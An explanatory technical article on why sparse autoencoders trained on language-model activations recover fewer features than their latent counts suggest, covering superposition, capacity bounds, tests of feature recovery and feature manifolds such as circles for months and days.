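# Why sparse autoencoders recover fewer features than their latent count suggests

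## What sparse autoencoders learn and what it means to recover a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations, or internal numbers, of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them into parts a person can interpret. Each part comes from one of the autoencoder's units, called latents. Each latent has its own direction in the space of activations, and together these directions form a dictionary. A feature is a property of the input that the larger network represents, such as "is written in French". Since 2023, dictionaries have grown from thousands of latents to tens of millions, and people often quote the number of latents as the number of features found.

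A sparse autoencoder can recover fewer features than it has latents, perhaps far fewer. One explanation is that some features lie on a curve or surface (a feature manifold) rather than along a line, so one common feature takes up many latents while rarer features get none. Other explanations don't require manifolds. For instance, some latents stop firing during training, and some duplicate each other. It is not known which of these matters most, partly because "feature" and "found" each have several meanings.

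### Activations as sums of directions

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a model's activation is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all the features present, where each w is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which the input determines. This is the linear representation hypothesis. They considered three working definitions of a feature and thought it unwise to commit to one early. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their wording had combined two claims: that every feature has a single dimension, and that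 features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim deeper, and a feature with several dimensions can satisfy it.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the other two. We read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then replacing any negative result with zero.

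| Strengths of the three features | Activation | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the reading is exact. With two active, each is read at half strength. When all three are equally strong, they cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish the result from an input with no features. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this tradeoff in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions.

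### The autoencoder, step by step

In a trained language model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large sample of activations, in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into N latent values, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its value, to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

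Here A and B are matrices learned in training, a and b are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of B are the latents' directions, usually of length one. N is the dictionary size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, 32 for every dimension, and tried sparsity levels from 80 to 320. The sparsity level, or L0, is the average number of latents active on one input.

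Training lowers a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The squared error term in the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 term, weighted by λ, penalizes latent activity. Without the L1 term, a large dictionary could reconstruct activations using hundreds of latents at a time that are individually meaningless.

In the plane with three features, suppose the dictionary has three latents that point exactly along the features, and the input contains only the first feature, at strength 2. A latent value of 2 rebuilds the activation perfectly and gives a loss of 2λ. The loss is slightly lower at 2 − λ/2, because the L1 penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. So the L1 penalty makes latents underestimate the strength of features even when every direction is right.

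Now suppose that features 1 and 2 often occur together, each at strength 1. Two latents can reconstruct their sum, for a penalty of 2λ. But the sum, (0.5, 0.87), also has length one, so a single extra latent pointing along it could reconstruct it for a penalty of λ. If the pair is common enough, that latent is worth adding, even though it would represent the co-occurrence of two features rather than a separate feature.

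In 2023, sparse autoencoders usually used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) developed TopK autoencoders for language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. These keep the k largest latent values on each input, set the others to zero, and have no L1 penalty in the loss. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent during training and set any value below it to zero.

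### How latents came to be counted as features

A latent is part of the autoencoder, and a feature is something the language model represents. Whether a given latent matches a feature has to be tested. The literature has often used one word for both since its early papers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if directions in activation space are meaningful, there should be some basic set of them, which they called features. They then used the same name for whatever directions their autoencoders learned. This did little harm in their setting, where they studied one layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For detailed work they chose a dictionary with 4,096, few enough to display every latent. They also left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

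The dictionaries then grew quickly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version describes dictionaries of "up to 34 million features". According to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, only 12 million of those 34 million latents were alive, meaning they had fired at least once in 10 million tokens. In their own paper, released in June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and with better training methods only 7 percent of the latents were dead.

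The paper by Gao and colleagues describes a "16 million latent autoencoder", while OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), refers to "16 million features in GPT‑4". The announcement does add the caveat that features are patterns "that we hope are human interpretable", but such caveats are often lost when other people describe the results. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison described Anthropic's earlier result as "millions of understandable features" in *6th June 2024*, an entry on his link blog.

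Carelessness only partly explains why people treat the number of latents as the number of features. Researchers choose the number of latents, so they know it exactly, but no one has a list of a language model's features to count. The two numbers also match in a simple case that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyze in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where every feature is either absent or present at a constant strength along one direction. One latent then captures a feature as well as possible and a second would add nothing, so the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most common features. In that case, 16 million latents would mean 16 million features, provided all the latents were alive and well trained.

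Specialists have also reasoned from latent counts. Olah wrote of an autoencoder that "resolved 13 million features" and used that figure as the baseline for guessing how many more the model must contain. If some of those latents share a feature, the baseline is too high, and the ratio of missing features to found ones is larger than the guess implies.

### Capacity, dictionary size and discovery count

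Capacity is how many features an activation space could hold. It has a definite value only once we specify how the features must be read back. The plane above holds two features if they can occur in any combination and a linear formula must recover their strengths, but at least three if only one occurs at a time and the readout can discard negative values. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that the literature discusses as capacity. None of them measures how many features a particular model has stored, and that number is unknown for trained language models.

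Dictionary size, N, is the number of latents. The discovery count, D(N), is the number of distinct features represented by at least one latent in a dictionary of size N. The notation comes from Michaud and colleagues, who can compute D(N) in their mathematical model because they specify the features themselves.

In an invented example, an activation space could hold 40 features under agreed conditions, and the model stores 25. One of them is the month of the year, which the model lays out as a circle in a plane, with January next to December. A researcher trains a dictionary of ten latents. Six are spaced 60 degrees apart around the circle, and each fires for two neighbouring months. The other four each follow a feature with a single direction: French text, legal language, DNA sequences and academic citations. The capacity is 40, the dictionary size is 10 and the discovery count is 5, which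 leaves 20 of the model's features without a latent.

A dictionary of ten latents can have a discovery count of D(10) = 5 without a circle or any other manifold. For example, five latents might follow five separate directions, two might never fire, two might be near copies of others, and one might represent a pair of features that tend to occur together. Explaining why a dictionary falls short therefore requires examining what the surplus latents are doing.

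### Senses of "recovered"

D(N) is only as clear as the definition of what it means for a feature to have a latent, and accurate reconstruction does not show that a feature has one. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, without discovering any structure. Researchers therefore use other tests, which can give conflicting results for the same dictionary.

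The most literal test compares directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from directions they had chosen, then scored each true direction by its cosine similarity with the nearest latent (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They report how many score above 0.8, which means lying within about 37 degrees of a latent. The test requires knowing the true directions, so it works on synthetic data but not on a language model. It also assumes that each feature has one direction. In the invented dictionary, every month lies 15 degrees from its nearest latent, a similarity of 0.97. Someone who listed the twelve months as twelve features would count them all as recovered, for a total of 16 features from ten latents.

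A more practical approach is to check when a latent fires. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish specificity, the chance that the concept is present given that the latent fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the latent fires given that the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure because one can read the texts on which the latent fired. Measuring sensitivity requires finding the concept wherever it occurs, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. The latents did not perfectly match the concepts the researchers had associated with them, and there was some evidence that several latents together represent one broad topic. Gao and colleagues ran a related test with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, scoring a dictionary on each task by the single latent that best predicted the answer. They concede that this test relies on strong assumptions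 about which features are natural.

On the invented circle, the answer depends on which concept one tests for. Suppose the twelve months are equally common. If the concept is "some month", the latent for January and February is always right when it fires, but it fires on only a sixth of the cases. If the concept is January, the latent fires on every case, but half the time it fires the month is February.

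The remaining sense of recovery applies to groups of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines subspace capture as the existence of a small, fixed group of latents whose combined output rebuilds every point of the manifold to within a set error. For a feature with one direction, one latent is enough. The six month latents fail this test even though their directions more than span the plane of the circle, because each month depends on a single latent and leaving any latent out loses two months. Researchers can still assemble such a group after training. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered the latents of trained autoencoders by direction, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and inspected the resulting shapes, some of which were circles.

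None of these tests shows that the language model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues note that showing this requires intervening on the feature and seeing the model's behaviour change. Even without this requirement, the count depends on how recovery is defined. The ten latents have recovered 5 features if a feature needs at least one latent, 16 if each month counts separately and a close direction is enough, and 4 if a small fixed group of latents must rebuild the whole feature.

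## How many features an activation space could hold

One can bound the capacity of an activation space by calculation, without training a model. For a space of 4,096 dimensions with 20 features present at once, the calculations below give answers from a few thousand features to more than a hundred billion, depending on the criterion for reading them back.

In these bounds, the space has d dimensions, the model stores m features in it, and at most k of them are present on any one input. The tolerance ε is the largest error allowed when reading a feature's strength, which lies between −1 and 1.

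### The smallest possible overlap

Once m exceeds d, some directions must overlap, and the Welch bound of 1974 limits how small the overlap can be. Among m directions of length one, at least one pair has a dot product whose size is at least

√( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) ).

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The dot products of all pairs of directions form an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m for the squares of the other m(m − 1) entries. The largest of these squares is at least their average, which is at least the square of the expression above.

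For three features in a plane the bound is 1/2, which equals the overlap of the three directions at 120 degrees in the previous section. In 4,096 dimensions the bound rises as m grows but never exceeds 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016. The Welch bound therefore places no limit on m for a reading scheme that tolerates overlaps of 0.02.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. The standard argument uses random directions whose coordinates are independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every direction has length one. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d independent values of ±1 and is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, its size exceeds a limit μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that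 any pair exceeds the limit is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). This bound is at most one when m ≤ exp(dμ²/4), so some set of about exp(dμ²/4) directions keeps every overlap within μ.

An activation space must have room for the feature directions and also allow each feature's strength to be recovered. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives that feature's strength to within ε. They asked how many dimensions are needed for both claims to hold for every combination of k features.

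Random directions answer half of that question. Read each feature by taking the dot product with its own direction. The result is the true strength plus interference from at most k other features, each contributing less than μ, so the error stays below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it within tolerance, and the number of features becomes

m ≈ exp( d(ε/k)²/4 ).

Turned around, d of order k² log m is enough.

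The table applies this formula to d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the tolerance at which a reading can still separate an absent feature (0) from a fully present one (1). Its values come from the formula alone, not from a trained model.

| Features present at once (k) | Largest allowed overlap (0.5/k) | Features guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 2.3 trillion |
| 4 | 0.125 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 0.100 | 28,000 |
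| 6 | 0.083 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 2 |

One can check the row for k = 5 by counting pairs. The 28,000 directions form about 392 million pairs, and each pair exceeds an overlap of 0.1 with probability at most 2·exp(−20.48), or about 2.55 in a billion. The product, which bounds the expected number of pairs over that limit, is just under one, so a suitable set exists. From k = 6 onward the formula gives fewer than the 4,096 features that an orthogonal basis holds, and at k = 20 it gives no useful bound.

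This collapse comes from the random construction and doesn't mean that the space is full. At k = 20 the overlaps must stay below 0.025, which is above the Welch limit of 0.016. One arrangement that meets this requirement combines the 4,096 coordinate axes with a second orthogonal basis whose entries are all +1/64 or −1/64 (the rows of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to length one). Directions within a basis are perpendicular, and any two from different bases overlap by exactly 1/64. Twenty present features can then disturb a reading by at most 20/64, or about 0.31. So the space holds at least 8,192 features at k = 20, twice as many as an orthogonal basis.

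### Why linear reading costs nearly k²

Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement can improve on the k² scaling by more than a logarithmic factor. For a fixed tolerance, d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

Showing that too many directions in too small a space must crowd together doesn't prove a limit on the number of features, because the vector that reads a feature need not be the direction that stores it. Suppose "cat" and "happy" have strongly overlapping directions. A reading vector for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction still recovers "cat" perfectly. Garg and colleagues even construct a case in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and every feature remains readable. (The construction needs long vectors. If all storing and reading vectors have length one and the tolerance is tiny, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide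 and different features must be nearly perpendicular.) Two sparse autoencoder latents with similar decoder directions therefore don't necessarily read the same thing.

The proof is therefore based on interference between features. Let entry (i, j) of an m × m matrix be the response of feature i's reading vector to feature j's direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. If some row had 2k other entries larger than ε/k in size, at least k of them would share a sign, and an input containing just those k features would make reading i wrong by more than ε. So it is enough to show that such a row exists whenever d is too small.

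The proof uses two older theorems. In one, Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. The interference matrix has rank at most d, because everything passes through the d-dimensional activation, and so does the part of the matrix for any group of features. So if d is below the stated order, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

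We can now represent the features as points in a graph, with a line between each interfering pair. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem (on how many lines a graph can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size), the graph must then have enough lines that the m reading vectors average at least 2k large interferences each. Some reading vector must therefore have at least 2k of them, which is the contradiction.

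### Other decoders and less hostile inputs

Both results apply to a single fixed linear map that must work for every combination of k features. Relaxing either condition greatly changes the feature count.

Compressed sensing allows a nonlinear decoder. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed in 2006 that d of order k log(m/k) is then enough to recover the strengths exactly. Their decoder picks the combination of strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among those that would produce the observed activation. It solves a new optimization problem for each activation, whereas a linear map applies the same weights every time. At fixed precision, d could not be much smaller, because identifying which k of m features are present takes at least k log₂(m/k) bits and each coordinate of the activation carries a fixed number of bits.

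*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for typical inputs with nonnegative feature strengths and no noise. Recovering which k of m possible features are present, and how strongly, takes about 2k log(m/k) random measurements. By this formula, a space with 4,096 dimensions could hold about 5.6 million features if 200 were present at once.

A sparse autoencoder can't take full advantage of this, since its encoder is a linear map followed by an offset and a ReLU or similar function. Garg and colleagues showed that their lower bound for on-or-off features still holds when an offset and an increasing activation function are added to a linear reading. A language model could in principle store features that only an optimizing decoder can read, but its next layer also begins with a linear map, so the model would have trouble using them in a single step.

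Capacity depends just as much on the inputs. The k² factor assumes the worst case, in which all k interference terms have the same sign. If the features active on an input are chosen independently of their directions, the terms mostly cancel, and the total interference is of order √(k/d). For random directions and random sets of on-or-off features, the results of Li and colleagues imply that a linear reading with a threshold halfway between off and on needs d of only about 8k log m. With 4,096 dimensions and k = 20, this gives m of about exp(25.6), or 130 billion. Because the formula is asymptotic and this case is finite, only the rough size of that number is meaningful. For the related task of detecting whether two given features are both present, they found that d must again be of order k² log m if an adversary can choose the features after seeing the directions.

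French words and French place names occur together far more often than chance would suggest, so text isn't random, but it isn't adversarial either. A trained model can also arrange its directions to suit these patterns. As Shi and colleagues note, two features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for a real language model.

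### How many features a network can compute

The counts so far assume only that features are stored in the activation and can be read from it. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French legal text" from "French" and "legal". Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many such combinations in parallel in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Each combination is the logical AND of two on-or-off inputs, and the inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They concluded that a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most order n²/log n output features, whereas the number of features it can store can grow exponentially with n.

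Their argument is based on counting bits. In a fixed architecture, the parameters alone determine which pairs of inputs the network combines. A list of m′ different pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, so specifying one order takes about m′ log m′ bits. Each order needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least that many bits. A network with a fixed number of n × n layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter holds only order n² bits, which limits m′ to order n²/log n. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that err on a minority of inputs by considering only lists that differ on many inputs. For n = 4,096, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million, but the limit is that number multiplied by an unknown constant.

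They also built networks that come close. Their construction uses on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and computes any list of m′ ANDs exactly, provided at most two inputs are active. In the simplest case, each output has a random set of neurons. The network sends both inputs to that set and subtracts one, so the neurons stay on only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap, which produces noise that the network removes by averaging over each set and thresholding. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this nearly quadratic capacity with that of an earlier template by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues. It describes the template as handling circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 262,000 at 4,096 dimensions.

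As Shi and colleagues point out, the n²/log n limit applies to an architecture that must be able to realize any list in the family, and a network built for one particular function may need much less. Hänni and colleagues, for example, give a layer for one fixed task, computing all the pairwise ANDs of its inputs, that needs fewer neurons than the limit would suggest. Adler and Shavit list as a limitation that their result covers only on-or-off features with very few active at once. Their conclusion that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of computed features is an extrapolation from AND gates, but it seems plausible for a language model, since much of what the model learns about the world is as arbitrary as a random list of pairs.

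### From a large capacity to an incomplete dictionary

The GPT-4 dictionary in the previous section had 16 million latents. Even if an activation space can hold billions of features, that alone doesn't show that the dictionary missed nearly all of the model's features.

A capacity bound describes what some arrangement of directions could achieve, but training may not find that arrangement or benefit from it. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped three of their five features when all five were common, although their two-dimensional activation space had room for overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues note that geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements but don't predict which one training selects. They also review work by Lecomte and colleagues in which some neurons came to respond to several features even though the network had room to give each feature its own neuron.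 Superposition-like mixing therefore doesn't prove that a network has run short of space.

Counting every readable feature also overstates what a network has learned. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni's group showed that a suitable layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its inputs readable. With 1,000 input features, that is 499,500 readable combinations in a layer that has learned nothing, so it seems unreasonable to expect a sparse autoencoder to have a latent for each one.

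The claim that capacity is huge depends on how many features are present at once, which nobody has measured in a language model. In the table, raising k from 4 to 5 cuts the guaranteed number of features by a factor of more than 300. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 80 or more latents active at a time, in 2,304 dimensions. Active latents aren't the same as present features, but suppose that 80 features are present at equal strength and all directions are random. The interference on a reading is typically about √(80/2,304), or 0.19. With 10,000 features in total, about 36 absent features would have readings above one half on each input. This shows that "practically unlimited" is a poor summary of the theory, but not that Gemma stores fewer than 10,000 features, because real features vary in strength and a network may tolerate some false readings.

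If a proven upper limit on the number of features were lower than the number of latents in a dictionary, some of those latents could not be separate features of the kind the limit counts. No such limit is available, because the lower bounds on d contain unspecified constants and rest on conditions that no one has verified for a trained model. A large capacity means that a dictionary could have missed many features, but whether it has missed any depends on what the model stores.

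### Features that need several dimensions

The counts above assume that each feature needs only one direction, but a feature could need a subspace of r dimensions, as the circle of months needs a plane. Fewer features would then fit, even in the simplest case, where all features are perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds 4,096 perpendicular lines but only 2,048 perpendicular planes, or in general 4,096/r perpendicular subspaces of r dimensions.

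When the subspaces overlap, the estimated dimension grows more steeply. The result of Garg and colleagues applies if we treat each of a feature's r coordinates as a separate feature. There are then mr directions in total, with up to kr active at once, and d of order (kr)² log(mr) suffices. For planes, this is roughly four times the dimension that suffices for one-dimensional features, though a better arrangement might need less.

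For a circle of radius one, the condition is indeed too pessimistic, because the two coordinates can't both be large. Their absolute values sum to at most √2, where two independent features could reach 2. Take k = 3 in the earlier example. The allowed overlap drops from 0.167 to 0.5/(3√2), or 0.118, and the formula gives about 1.5 million directions. That makes 750,000 circles, compared with 2.3 trillion single directions. (This is again arithmetic from the random construction, with the error measured on each coordinate.)

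Counting each month as a feature changes the comparison. Twelve separate month directions, of which only one is active at a time, add at most one unit of strength to the interference on other readings, while a circle adds up to √2. In a high-dimensional space that already relies on superposition, the separate directions therefore use slightly less capacity, since a few extra directions barely affect log m. Without superposition, the circle uses less, because it takes up two dimensions where separate months would need twelve. Capacity alone gives no firm reason to expect a model to use either layout.

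## Features that fill a curve or surface instead of a line

The circle of months is a simple feature manifold, the curve or surface that one feature's values trace out in activation space. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. One angle is enough to locate a month, so the circle has intrinsic dimension 1. It lies in a plane but not on a straight line, so its ambient dimension is 2. The intrinsic and ambient dimensions are 1 and 3 for a coiled spring, and 2 and 3 for the surface of a ball.

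Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to such shapes by writing an activation as

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

where the sum runs over the features present on the input. Here mᵢ is a point on feature i's manifold, and the function fᵢ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line starting at the origin), then fᵢ(mᵢ) is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. In general, manifold i lies in a flat space of kᵢ dimensions, and superposition arises when the kᵢ add up to more than d. Bhalla and colleagues chose this formula as a setting they could analyse and don't claim that language models satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because it is still an open question whether real representations are as smooth as the strict definition requires.

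### Value and intensity

A text can mention March in passing or be entirely about it, so the month feature needs an intensity as well as a value. In Olah's account for Anthropic, intensity scales the vector, so each point on the manifold extends into a ray and the whole shape shrinks towards zero as intensity falls. Because the vector's length represents intensity, a change of month must change its direction. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) writes a feature's contribution as ρ(x)·v(x), where ρ is the intensity and v is a unit vector that depends on the value. If a feature has only one direction, v is constant.

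Because a ray is one-dimensional, the formula of Bhalla and colleagues counts intensity as a coordinate and would give the months two dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) leave intensity out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* and call a curve of values a one-dimensional feature manifold. The dimensions given above for the circle follow their convention.

Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a linear probe (a dot product with a trained vector) can detect "March" whether it lies on a circle or has its own direction. People often cite successful probes as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Olah points out that this evidence supports the hypothesis's claim about adding and scaling but doesn't show whether features are one-dimensional.

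### Neither separable nor a mixture

Any two unrelated features, plotted together, also fill a region of a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore wanted a test for when such a region is a single feature. They consider only the inputs on which the candidate feature is active, and allow any rotation and shift of its coordinates. The feature is reducible if some choice splits the coordinates into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

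- The two groups are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- On some share of inputs the second group is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere, which makes the feature a mixture. If each breed of dog has its own direction, then on every text about a beagle the coordinates of all the other breeds are zero.

A continuous unit circle is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into independent coordinates or a mixture of lower-dimensional features. Its coordinates are dependent because when the horizontal one is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. The circle isn't a mixture because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

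Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits inside a thin band around a line. The band extends on each side of the line by ε times the inputs' root-mean-square distance from it, and they used ε = 0.1 for the days of the week.

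This definition implies that a perfect, evenly filled circle has a mixture index of 22 percent, while twelve equally common points spaced evenly around the same circle have an index of 25 percent. By the strict definition those points are a mixture, because a line through two neighbours contains a sixth of the inputs. This matters for months and days, because the relaxed score barely distinguishes a continuous feature from a dozen discrete points.

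### Distance along the curve tracks meaning

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every pair. A feature that is only present or absent has one value. A feature for the month of the year has twelve, with distances measured around the calendar. Their first assumption is that there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and directions, so an ordered quantity becomes an open curve and a cycle becomes a loop.

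Their second assumption concerns nearby values. If two values are a distance δ apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v is g(δ²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1. Because both vectors have length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(δ²) ≈ −2g′(0)·δ².

A small step of size δ in meaning therefore moves the vector by √(−2g′(0))·δ, with the same constant everywhere on the manifold. Length along the curve is the sum of these small steps, so it is proportional to distance in meaning. For a plane circle, cos δ ≈ 1 − δ²/2, so g′(0) is −1/2, the constant is 1, and arc length equals angle. The result doesn't apply to straight-line distances between points far apart.

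They tested this on years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The years lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But distances along the curve aren't proportional to the number of years between two dates, because recent years are further apart. When they replaced each year by log(2019 − year), distances on that scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901 on this scale. They chose it after the plain scale had failed, so the 0.99 shows a good fit rather than a successful prediction. For dates of the year, ordinary distances around the calendar worked without rescaling, with a correlation of 0.97 in embeddings from an OpenAI text-embedding model. To get such fits, they had to keep only the first few principal components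 (the directions along which the data vary most), and the discarded ones often had structure of their own.

Measuring distance by the model's behaviour avoids having to guess the right scale. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances along the weekday and month curves in a language model's activations with distances along matching curves in its behaviour, and reports that the two correlate strongly.

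### Ripples

A curve can bend into more dimensions than its topology requires. When Modell and colleagues plotted the representations of months and days in the open model Mistral 7B, the loops looked circular from above but also rose and fell along a third axis. Gurnee and colleagues call such curves rippled.

The months could lie on a plane circle, (cos θ, sin θ), or on a rippled loop in four dimensions, (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2. In both cases, the angle θ determines the month and every vector has length one. The cosine similarities between months follow from these formulas.

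| Months apart | Similarity on the plane circle | Similarity on the rippled loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.18 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 |

Adjacent months are 0.80 apart on the rippled loop and 0.52 apart on the circle, so the ripples make neighbours easier to tell apart. But similarity no longer falls steadily as months get further apart. It drops below zero and then rises again, an effect Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

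"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. The study looked at how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would have suggested that the model represents the count along a single direction.

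Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction wouldn't work. First, to keep 150 counts distinguishable along one ray, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first, and the model's normalization steps would shrink that difference. Second, comparing two counts is easier with more dimensions. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. The head then responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Using 150 perpendicular directions would also keep the counts apart but would be wasteful, and the best approximation in a few dimensions is a rippled curve. Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve is also useful because, if it bends enough, a linear map can read off functions such as the square or cube of a value.

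The curve also affects what the model does. Erasing its six-dimensional subspace from an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation within that subspace with the average for other character counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

Attempts to repeat the study on open models have had mixed results. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports latents whose activity rises and falls with position in the line, much as in Haiku. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) covers only part of the original work and reports a result contrary to Anthropic's.

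### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with such shapes. They used 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although its activations also contain circles of days and months. A model can therefore have these circles without being able to use them for this arithmetic.

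"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" fitted a circle to the top five principal components of Mistral's and Llama's activations for the starting day or month in calendar arithmetic problems. It then moved a prompt's point to another position on the circle, say from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a different prompt.

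A fitted circle could be an artefact of the fitting, since the researchers supply the angles. They therefore repeated the weekday experiment in layer 8 of Mistral with a plane obtained by clustering sparse autoencoder latents. They subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher. The fitted circle gave −2.58 and the plane gave −2.01. When they applied the same circle and plane to layer 6, the circle had almost no effect (0.029), while the plane still gave −2.32.

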